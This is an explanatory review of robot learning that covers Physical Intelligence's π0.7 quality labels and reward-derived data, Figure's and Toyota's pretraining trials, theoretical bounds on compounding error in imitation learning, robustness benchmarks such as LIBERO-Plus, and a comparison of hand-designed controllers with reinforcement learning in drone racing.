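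When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recordings for that task reached.

An invented example shows how this changes behaviour. Suppose robots grip a shirt by the corner in 30% of recordings and by the middle in 70%, and that people gave a 5 to 80% of the corner recordings and 10% of the middle ones. Without labels, the model would learn to grip the corner 30% of the time. Among the recordings with a 5, however, 77% show the corner grip, so a prompt that asks for a 5 raises the rate to 77%. Ai and colleagues can also exaggerate the effect of the labels:

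$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid o,C)\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid o,C)}{\pi(a\mid o,C')}\right]^{\beta}$$

The prompt $C'$ is $C$ without the labels. With $\beta = 1.3$, the lowest value they used, the corner grip would rise to 98% in this example.

The labels therefore reintroduce much of the task specification, through the prompt instead of the loss. A quality score functions partly as a reward, since somebody has watched the recording and judged how well the robot did. It is easier to supply than a reward function because nobody has to write a formula for a neatly folded shirt. A subgoal image is more like the target temperature in a heating controller, because it shows the state the robot should reach.

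The labels also determined whether more data helped. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings, with and without labels. Adding poorer recordings kept improving performance when the model had labels, but could make it worse when it didn't.

### What π0.7 inherited from reward training

Physical Intelligence had earlier used rewards to train a separate specialist for each of several tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in _π*0.6_, started from a pretrained general model, fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task, and then let the robot practise. They labelled the outcome of each attempt, and experts sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained before success. From its estimates $V$ and the rewards $r$, the researchers calculated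 the advantage of each action:

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, so that $V$ is minus the expected number of steps remaining. A robot making coffee is expected to need 600 more steps, and 50 steps later it is expected to need 500. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, because the robot cut the expected remaining steps by 100 while taking only 50. If it had knocked over the cup and needed 640 more steps, the advantage would have been −90. The model then trains on all the recordings, each labelled to show whether the action had a high advantage, and in use it is prompted for high-advantage actions. This is much like π0.7's quality labels, except that the label comes from a reward.

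On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One specialist made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work that used rewards to improve vision-language-action models on simpler jobs, such as moving a bowl or pushing objects across a table. This work includes a 2025 study of robot self-improvement by Ghasemipour and colleagues.

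Pretraining probably makes this kind of practice much more efficient, because reward training needs some successes to learn from, as it does with language models. A robot that started with random movements would almost never make an espresso.

π0.7 is a single model with no fine-tuning for particular tasks. It performed about as well as the specialists at folding T-shirts and shorts, folding button-up shirts, making espresso and building boxes, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour. This might suggest that prediction from broad data can replace reward training. But π0.7's training data included recordings that the specialists had made during their own reward training.

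Ai and colleagues also trained a version of π0.7 without any recordings of the robots' past autonomous runs from evaluations. It did significantly worse on all four tasks, especially in successes per hour. In its own announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence attributes the model's performance on these tasks to distilling experience from reward training into it. π0.7 therefore inherited some of what the specialists had learned from reward, even though its own training objective contained no reward.

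The experiment can't show how large that part was, because the excluded runs also included failures and runs from robots without reward training. Failed runs show situations that careful demonstrators avoid, such as a shirt that has slipped off the table, and this alone could improve robustness. Removing only the runs from reward-trained specialists would have separated the two effects. The result matches the experiments with language models, in which examples written by reward-trained models brought supervised fine-tuning close to reward training.

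### New combinations of robot, task and place

The laundry, espresso and box tasks were all in π0.7's training data. A harder test used a pair of large industrial robot arms called UR5es. π0.7 had trained on UR5es doing other jobs and on smaller robots folding laundry, but never on UR5es folding anything.

The robot folded a T-shirt on 80% of attempts when given subgoal images. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had folded laundry with the smaller robot, controlled the same arms remotely for three attempts each, without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, although with so few attempts their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 91%. The operators were using an awkward machine, so the result doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand.

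π0.7 did more than replay movements from the smaller robot. Operators of that robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. This is good evidence that the model can handle a new combination of task and robot.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether the robot would follow an instruction that contradicted its training data. In those data, robots always cleared tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the reverse. The company's earlier models struggled, but π0.7 did much better. It needed subgoal images to succeed at a second reversed task, moving food from a microwave to a fridge. These tests help show whether a robot pursues the intended goal, because a robot can handle every plate perfectly and still put it in the usual tub instead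 of where it was told to.

The company's best-known example of a new task is using an air fryer. When someone asked the robot to load a sweet potato without coaching it, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on the coaching instructions, and the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a live coach. They needed no new recordings of the movements, but a person had still explained the task step by step.

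The company searched its training data for anything similar to this task and found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some data from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It described these as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The clip shows a different robot, so the model still had to adapt the movement, but the task was more familiar than the company's description suggests.

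Ai and colleagues accept that they can't be sure which tasks are truly unseen and that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations. They regard remixing as the essence of generalisation and say that the practical result is similar either way. That is fair if the only concern is whether the robot can cook the potato. The distinction matters more for predicting which appliance the robot will manage next, since a model that relies on similar examples in its training data is likely to fail without them.

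π0.7 was also less reliable on new work. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on, but between 60% and 80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot.

### Which data helped?

Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their data with the greatest variety of tasks and retrained the model. It did substantially worse on short unseen tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker. Removing a random 20% did much less harm, so variety mattered separately from quantity, as it did for small transformers learning regression.

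In 2025, Physical Intelligence trained versions of an earlier model, π0.5, each without one of its sources of data. The table shows how often the robot followed instructions and, for the familiar test, how often it succeeded.

| Training data | Familiar: followed | Familiar: succeeded | Out-of-distribution: followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 86% | 82% | 80% |
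| Without older recordings of other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| Without stationary robots in many other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% |

The full model scored higher on the out-of-distribution test than on the familiar one, probably because the tests differ in difficulty, so only scores within the same column can be compared. Web data made almost no difference on familiar instructions but added 14 points on out-of-distribution ones, a benefit that testing only familiar instructions would have missed. Recordings from many homes made the largest difference, even though they came from robots that couldn't move around.

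Videos of people are much cheaper to collect than recordings of robots, but *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that human videos helped only once a model had pretrained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. After that pretraining, adding the videos nearly doubled performance in settings that appeared only in the human data. The researchers think this is because varied pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot movements in a similar way.

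### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, relied much more heavily on human data for Helix 2.5, announced in September 2026. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes the dataset, Index, which the company collects through a phone app. According to Levi, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, contributors also use wearable cameras, and together they add about 35 minutes of video every second. That is equivalent to 2,100 people recording at once.

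Figure tested the robot in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners nearly met, or make a bed. It got no credit for finishing part of a task, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. Figure used one version of the model for each chore and did not adjust it between homes.

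Figure had fine-tuned the model for each chore on recordings made elsewhere. "Zero-shot" here means that the robot could do a familiar chore in a new home, with toys, towels and bedding it had not seen before.

The most informative part of the test compared two versions of the model with the same design, training settings and task recordings. One started from random parameters and the other from a model pretrained on Index. In blind evaluations, the pretrained version completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Most accounts, including Infobae's, give the other version's success rate as 9%, while Levi gives 8.3%. By either figure, pretraining raised the success rate more than sixfold.

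Because everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that broad pretraining improved competence in new homes. It doesn't show how much performance the robot lost by leaving familiar surroundings, since both versions were tested in the same unfamiliar homes. It also doesn't show that human video is the best use of the money, because Figure compared Index with no pretraining. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a pretrained vision-language model, which would have been a harder baseline to beat. All 30 homes were also in one region.

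A success rate of 56% is too low for a household robot that works unsupervised, but the strict scoring makes the individual movements look less reliable than they are. If tidying a room takes 14 pickups and each succeeds 96% of the time, the robot tidies the whole room only 56% of the time. At 99% per pickup, it succeeds 87% of the time, and at 99.9%, nearly 99% of the time. The last few percentage points on each movement therefore determine whether a person still has to check the room.

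### Blind trials with and without fine-tuning

Toyota Research Institute tested large behaviour models, its name for robot policies pretrained on many tasks, against policies trained from scratch on one task. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* describes pretraining on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks that the institute recorded itself. The researchers ran 1,800 real-world trials, blind and in random order, and a larger number in simulation.

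The table covers 16 simulated tasks that were in the pretraining data, usually with 200 trials for each policy and condition. It counts the tasks on which the pretrained policy was statistically better or worse than the single-task one.

| Pretrained policy | Conditions | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the task | Ordinary | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | Shifted | 10 | 5 | 1 |
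| Not fine-tuned | Ordinary | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Not fine-tuned | Shifted | 4 | 10 | 2 |

After fine-tuning, pretraining helped more under distribution shift than under ordinary conditions. Pretrained policies had more statistically significant wins under shift, and their overall lead in success rate also grew. The count of wins alone can exaggerate the change, because a small increase in the gap can push several tasks past the threshold for significance. Most policies still did worse under shift, so pretraining reduced the drop in performance but did not prevent it.

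Fine-tuned models also needed only a fraction of the demonstrations that a single-task policy did to learn tasks absent from pretraining, and they were again more robust when conditions differed from those in training. Unlike Figure's test, these trials involved new tasks as well as new conditions, although the models first had to be trained on demonstrations of each new task.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did about as well overall as the single-task policies in simulation, but on real robots it was never clearly better on any individual task and was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons. After the trials, the researchers found an error in how they had scaled the pretraining data, which may have lowered these scores.

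π0.7 needed no fine-tuning to match specialists on familiar tasks, so Toyota's result is not a general limit on pretrained robots. The two projects differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Physical Intelligence had tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations for its earlier reward-trained model, and π0.7 also had quality labels and past robot runs to learn from.

Fine-tuning sometimes hurt performance. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time under ordinary conditions, well below both the single-task policy and the same model before fine-tuning. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts, but it no longer froze when the researchers changed the conditions.

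## Why do small changes break robots trained by imitation?

Most policies in Toyota's trials did worse when conditions changed. One reason is that a robot's movements determine what it sees next. Suppose a robot trained on recordings of skilled people is putting a plug in a socket, and its gripper ends up a centimetre too far to the left. Skilled people seldom make that error, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. The robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong too, and may take it further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

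### How quickly mistakes add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, and each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1. The learner's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ can then exceed the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$:

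$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which would mean that every step went wrong. This is a worst case, because it assumes that one mistake can ruin everything after it. Even if the learner never recovers from its first mistake, it makes some correct moves before that, and the expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37$$

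If the learner recovered from each mistake at once, it would average one bad step. The squared growth is easiest to see when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.01%, a learner that never recovers from its first mistake averages 0.5 bad steps in a 100-step task and 2.0 in a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length quadruples the average number of bad steps.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches, and retrain it on the answers. If the learner has error rate $\varepsilon$ in its own runs, its extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u = 1$, the 1% learner loses at most one step in 100. But if a robot drops a glass, even an expert can't undo the damage, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. The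 linear bound therefore holds only if an expert could repair the mistakes, and the method needs an expert who is willing to watch the robot. Physical Intelligence used similar corrections from experts who took over while its robots practised.

### When the penalty vanishes, and when it explodes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can sometimes avoid any penalty for longer tasks. They analysed the loss used in next-token prediction, applied to an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward that the learner loses relative to the expert is at most

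$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations. For a task with a reward of 1 for success, a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 14,000 demonstrations, the learner's success rate is at most one percentage point below the expert's, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

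This is consistent with the older bound. A learner that errs on 1% of steps will still depart from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of any departure during a run, given the number of demonstrations. The learner and expert act identically until the first departure, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control.

The guarantee holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's, the learner uses shared parameters at every step instead of learning a separate rule for each, and the total reward stays fixed as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the task's length.

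The argument also requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly. That is possible with words or chess moves, but a robot will almost never reproduce a joint angle to the last decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small differences can grow exponentially.

In a simplified version of their argument, a robot has strayed from its path by a distance $x$. Without correction, its next deviation will be either $1.1x$ or $-1.1x$, depending on a property of the robot. The learner can't tell which from demonstrations that never leave the path. If it applies a correction $kx$, the deviation is multiplied by either $k+1.1$ or $k-1.1$. Choosing $k=-1.1$ removes the deviation on one kind of robot and more than doubles it on the other. Whatever the value of $k$, at least one of the multipliers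 is 1.1 or more in size, and a multiplier of 1.1 turns a 1 mm deviation into 117 mm in 50 steps.

The main theorem is more surprising because it covers stable systems, in which disturbances die away by themselves. In some of these systems, the error still grows with the number of steps $T$, at least in proportion to $1.05^T$, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. This applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth rule based on the present state, provided that any random noise in the rule is the same in every state. In some unstable systems, the factor is $2^T$, whatever kind of rule the method produces.

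In a simulation of one of the difficult stable systems, random movements did better than every learned policy. The system would have settled if left alone, but the learned corrections kept disturbing it. As ordinary imitation training went on, prediction error on demonstrations held out from training fell while the robot's performance got worse.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth with task length |
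|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, plain imitation | fixed error rate per step; mistakes may be permanent | up to the square |
| Ross and colleagues, with corrections | expert advises on the learner's own runs; mistakes are repairable | linear |
| Foster and colleagues | exact matching is possible; shared parameters; fixed total reward | none |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | continuous actions; unknown dynamics; smooth, simple policy | exponential in the worst case |

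These theorems prove that some problems are hard, but they don't establish whether folding a towel is one of them. Foster and colleagues found that a simulated walking robot did no worse on longer runs, although its actions were continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues also identified ways around their main result. A robot can carry out several movements before looking again, or use a policy whose randomness depends on the situation. Demonstrations that stray widely enough from the ideal path also help, because they show how to return to it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these remedies, carrying out several movements at a time and using demonstrations that stray from the ideal path. π0.7 carries out movements in batches and generates them from random numbers, so the theorem for simple policies doesn't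 directly apply to it.

### Learning the wrong cue

A robot can also fail because it has learned to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking well from the light, since a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. When the model drives, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that relies on the light doesn't start braking. A model with the dashboard masked out has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives better.

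Tests on more recordings from the same drivers won't reveal the problem. De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment that compared models with and without access to the car's past positions. The model with the history was better at predicting demonstrations held out of training, but when it controlled the car, it covered just over half the distance the other model did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. De Haan and colleagues saw the same pattern in the video game Pong when they printed the previous action on the screen.

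To solve this, the researchers trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found out which subset the expert really used. They either asked an expert about situations where versions of the network using different subsets disagreed, or tried the versions out and compared their rewards. This needed far fewer questions than DAgger but, as in the hospital example, the original recordings alone were not enough.

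### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Even a model that predicts the expert perfectly can go wrong when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

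Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which carries no information about the prize's location $\theta$:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1$$

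$$P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

Ortega and colleagues call the first answer a self-delusion. A robot could make the same mistake if its demonstrators already knew which drawer held a tool. It might open a drawer at random and then keep searching it, because the open drawer in the recordings was always the right one.

The problem disappears if the model can see what the expert knew, for instance because the drawers have labels. Rich camera images and detailed instructions should therefore reduce it. But Ortega and colleagues warn that it can also arise when a user asks a model for a particular outcome, because the model may infer that circumstances are favourable. Prompting π0.7 for work of quality 5 carries this risk in principle, if some demonstrations went well for reasons the cameras didn't show.

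*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes both failures in terms of a hidden common cause. In the driving example, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. But fixing causal confusion requires the model to learn which inputs matter, while fixing self-delusion requires it to stop treating its own actions as evidence.

### Seven kinds of change

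LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, on which many robot models now score above 90%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the same tasks with seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for four of them.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
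| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose reduced performance the most overall. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped, because moving the main camera doesn't affect its view. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after the main camera moved. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was somewhere new, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach. Combined changes reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict.

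The models' tolerance of reworded instructions was misleading. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined the robot tended to go for the original object. It could still pick things up, so it failed more because it did not pursue the intended goal than because it lost competence.

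Chen and colleagues tested more parts of the system in LIBERO-MOR, including faults in the robot's sense of its own position and in the delivery of its commands. The seven models kept between 50% and 65% of their ordinary success rate. Covering part of the camera image reduced success the most, leaving an average of 33% of the ordinary rate, followed by errors in the gripper's reported position, which left 39%.

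Delaying commands hurt every model, leaving them with 48% of their ordinary success on average. At the longest delay, five steps, no model kept more than 45%. When up to a fifth of the commands were randomly dropped instead, models kept 70%. This makes sense if a dropped command mostly loses time, while a delayed one moves the arm based on where it used to be.

### Repairing the view

When a camera moves, the robot's correct movements stay the same and only the picture changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, therefore suspected that the models had kept their motor skills but were misreading the positions of objects. To test this, they froze π0.5 and adjusted only the numerical features $F$ that its vision network produces:

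$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

Each feature gets one scaling factor from $\gamma$ and one shift from $\beta$, about 4,000 numbers in all. With these trained on a single demonstration per task, success from new viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million parameters inside the vision network raised it to 90.8%. A correction as small as the first could hardly have taught the model to manipulate objects, so the model must still have had most of the skill it seemed to have lost.

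Other methods avoid the need for a new demonstration. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to redraw each camera image from the original camera's viewpoint. Under the largest camera shifts tested, of up to 15 cm and 60°, this raised π0.5's success rate in simulation from 45.0% to 92.5% without retraining the robot model. However, someone must first measure the new camera's position precisely, because the researchers found that moving a wrist camera by 3 cm could halve the success rate.

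CamVLA, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, needs no such measurement. It predicts the movement as seen from the camera, estimates how the camera is turned relative to the robot, and rotates the movement to match. If the camera has turned by 90°, for example, "left" in the picture may mean "forward" for the arm. On real robots, CamVLA raised π0's average success after a 15° camera turn from 16.0% to 29.3%, still far below the 79.0% it achieved with the cameras in their usual places. These methods may therefore work less well in a workshop or kitchen than their near-complete repairs in simulation suggest.

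A new starting pose may require movements that the demonstrations don't contain. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The finding that lost skills are easy to recover therefore applies to changes in what the robot sees, and much less clearly to unfamiliar arm positions.

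### Do these benchmarks test broad training?

Developers pretrained several of the models in these tests, including π0 and π0.5, on broad data, but then fine-tuned them on LIBERO's narrow set of scenes. The scores therefore don't measure how robust the models were before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have made them less robust, as it did CLIP.

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same pretrained π0.5 model in different ways, with the wrist camera blocked. After fine-tuning on data from one fixed camera, the model succeeded 91.1% of the time in the usual view but only 16.8% after the camera moved. Fine-tuning on many camera positions raised success after the move to 74.7%. Training on matched pairs of views of the same scene, with a penalty for proposing different movements for each view, raised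 it to 87.2%. On a real robot with the camera in an unfamiliar position, the full method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%.

Broad pretraining did not protect π0.5 from the effects of fine-tuning with a single camera. The low benchmark scores are therefore good evidence about a common way of deploying robots, in which a buyer adapts a pretrained model with a few recordings from one fixed setup. They are weaker evidence about a model like π0.7, which runs without task-specific fine-tuning.

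The successes in unseen homes also leave this question open, because a new home changes the room and the objects but not the position of the cameras on a humanoid's body. To find out whether broad training helps with the changes that did the most damage in LIBERO-Plus, researchers would have to move the cameras and alter the starting pose of a broadly trained robot before any narrow fine-tuning.

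## How do reward-trained and hand-designed controllers fail outside their intended conditions?

A robot trained by imitation is likely to fail when it reaches a position that its demonstrators never visited. Control engineers avoid this problem by calculating each movement from a model of the system. This gives an answer for every position, but the answer is only as accurate as the model. A reinforcement learning system instead learns by practising, usually in simulation, and what it learns may depend on details of the practice. Model-based control and reinforcement learning share much of their mathematics, as Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, but they tend to fail in different ways.

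### A controller for one unstable machine

Suppose a balancing machine leans by $x$ degrees, and the lean grows by half at every step unless a motor applies a correction $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + u_t$$

An engineer who wants little lean and little motor effort might choose the cost

$$C = \sum_t \left(x_t^2 + 2u_t^2\right)$$

With a linear model and a quadratic cost, the best rule makes the correction proportional to the lean. To find the proportion, write $Px^2$ for the lowest total cost achievable from a lean of $x$. This must equal the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from wherever that step leads:

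$$Px^2 = \min_u\left[x^2 + 2u^2 + P(1.5x+u)^2\right]$$

The minimum is at $u = -1.5Px/(2+P)$. Substituting this back gives $P = 4$, so the rule is $u = -x$. Engineers call such a rule a linear-quadratic regulator. With this rule, a lean of 4 degrees falls to 2, 1 and 0.5 degrees over the next three steps. Starting from 1 degree, the total cost is 4. A weaker correction of $-0.8x$ would raise the total cost to 4.47 because the lean lasts longer, and a stronger one of $-1.2x$ would raise it to 4.26 because the motor works harder.

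If the model is exact, the motor has no limits and the sensor is accurate, the lean provably shrinks to zero from any starting point. The engineer can also bound the effect of small faults. If gusts add up to 1 degree per step, the lean eventually stays within about 2 degrees, and a sensor error of up to 1 degree has the same effect. Larger faults can break the guarantee:

| Fault | What happens under the rule $u = -x$ |
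|---|---|
| The lean really grows by 90% per step | It still shrinks, but only by 10% per step |
| The lean really grows by 110% per step | It grows by 10% per step |
| The motor delivers 40% of each correction | It grows by 10% per step |
| Each correction arrives one step late | The machine rocks back and forth forever |
| The motor can correct at most 1 degree per step, and the lean is above 2 | No rule can bring the machine back |

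An engineer can work out the limits of a hand-designed controller before building anything, which is a large part of its appeal. But the calculation covers only the faults that someone thought to include.

### Planning ahead under limits

Model predictive control builds limits such as the motor's into the calculation. For the balancing machine, the controller could solve this problem at every step:

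$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(x_k^2+2u_k^2\right)+4x_N^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=1.5x_k+u_k,\ \ |u_k|\le 1,\ \ |x_N|\le 1$$

The planner carries out only the first correction, measures the lean again and replans. Suppose the machine is upright and a push is known to be coming that will add 3.5 degrees of lean during the second step. The rule $u=-x$ does nothing until after the push, when the machine is already beyond recovery. A planner that includes the push in its model can lean the machine the other way first. Two full corrections leave it leaning 1 degree after the push, which the motor can handle.

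Because every plan must end with $|x_N|\le 1$, a controller that has a permitted plan at the start is guaranteed to have one at every later step. From a lean of 1 degree or less, the simple rule $u=-x$ stays within the motor's limit and keeps reducing the lean, so the controller can reuse the rest of its old plan and add one correction from the rule. The final term of the cost function, $4x_N^2$, ensures that the cost of the best plan falls at each step, so the lean goes to zero. Both guarantees assume that the model is exact and that there are no unexpected pushes.

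Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, proved a similar result for a racing drone. Their controller must keep the drone inside an imaginary tunnel that narrows at each gate, and every plan must end on a precomputed loop that the drone could fly indefinitely. In practice, however, they replaced the tunnel's hard walls with a steep penalty for leaving it, because a small error in the model or the estimated position could put the drone just outside, where the hard version might permit no plan. The software also had to find each plan in a fraction of a second and sometimes failed.

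The proof therefore covers a stricter controller than the one that flew. Krinner and colleagues say the change did not affect safety in practice, and their drone never crashed in real-world tests averaged over ten flights. That is good evidence, but ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

*From Shadow to Light* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) gives soft robots and autonomous vehicles in unstructured surroundings as examples of systems for which nobody has an accurate enough model. It also notes that reinforcement learning can work without such a model but often has limited safety guarantees.

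### Why reward training won a drone race

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reward-trained and hand-designed controllers in drone racing, where small errors cause crashes. The drone had to fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible. The study tested two hand-designed controllers, trajectory tracking and contouring control. Trajectory tracking follows a fastest route that specifies where the drone should be at every moment and takes hours to compute beforehand. Contouring control follows a path but sets its own speed along it.

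The reinforcement learning policy had no route to follow. Its reward at each step was the progress towards the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for turning fast:

$$r_k = \lVert g_k-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g_k-p_k\rVert-0.01\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert$$

Here $g_k$ is the centre of the gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. A drone that moves from 5.0 to 4.7 metres from the gate while rotating at 5 radians per second receives a reward of 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. The reward is −10 for a crash and 10 for finishing the race.

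The controllers planned with the same simple model of the drone that the policy trained in. Song and colleagues then tested all three methods in simulation from 50 starting positions, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and success rate.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, with a delay and varied thrust and drag | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
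| More realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The designed controllers were slightly faster when they finished under the simple model, but much less reliable. A fastest route uses all the available thrust, so a drone that drifts off it has none left for corrections. Engineers can leave a margin by planning with less thrust than the drone has. Earlier researchers did this and made trajectory tracking succeed on every real flight, though it slowed the lap to 6.12 seconds. They also tuned contouring control by hand to fly reliably with a lap time of about 5.8 seconds. The comparison is therefore about reliability at the limit of the drone's speed.

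To test whether the method or the objective explained the result, Song and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a policy to minimise the designed controller's tracking cost. The policy did this less well than model predictive control, and both failed in the realistic simulation. They then trained a policy to maximise progress through the gates instead. It passed every gate in that simulation, even though they had not varied the drone's physics during training. They concluded that reinforcement learning did better because it "optimizes a better objective", not because it is a better optimiser.

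Tracking a planned route is a worse objective than rewarding progress because the route may become impossible to follow. If the battery weakens and the drone falls behind schedule, the tracking objective rewards catching up, even if that means cutting a corner and hitting a gate. The progress reward has no schedule, so the drone can take any path it can still fly.

Song and colleagues wrote that classic optimal control can't optimise this reward because it is not a smooth, bowl-shaped function. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, avoided this problem with a controller that doesn't need a smooth function. It generates thousands of random variations on its current plan, simulates each with the model, and averages them with weights proportional to $e^{-J/\lambda}$, where $J$ is the cost of a plan. They set $\lambda = 0.01$, so a plan whose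 cost is 0.01 higher than another's gets 37% of the other's weight.

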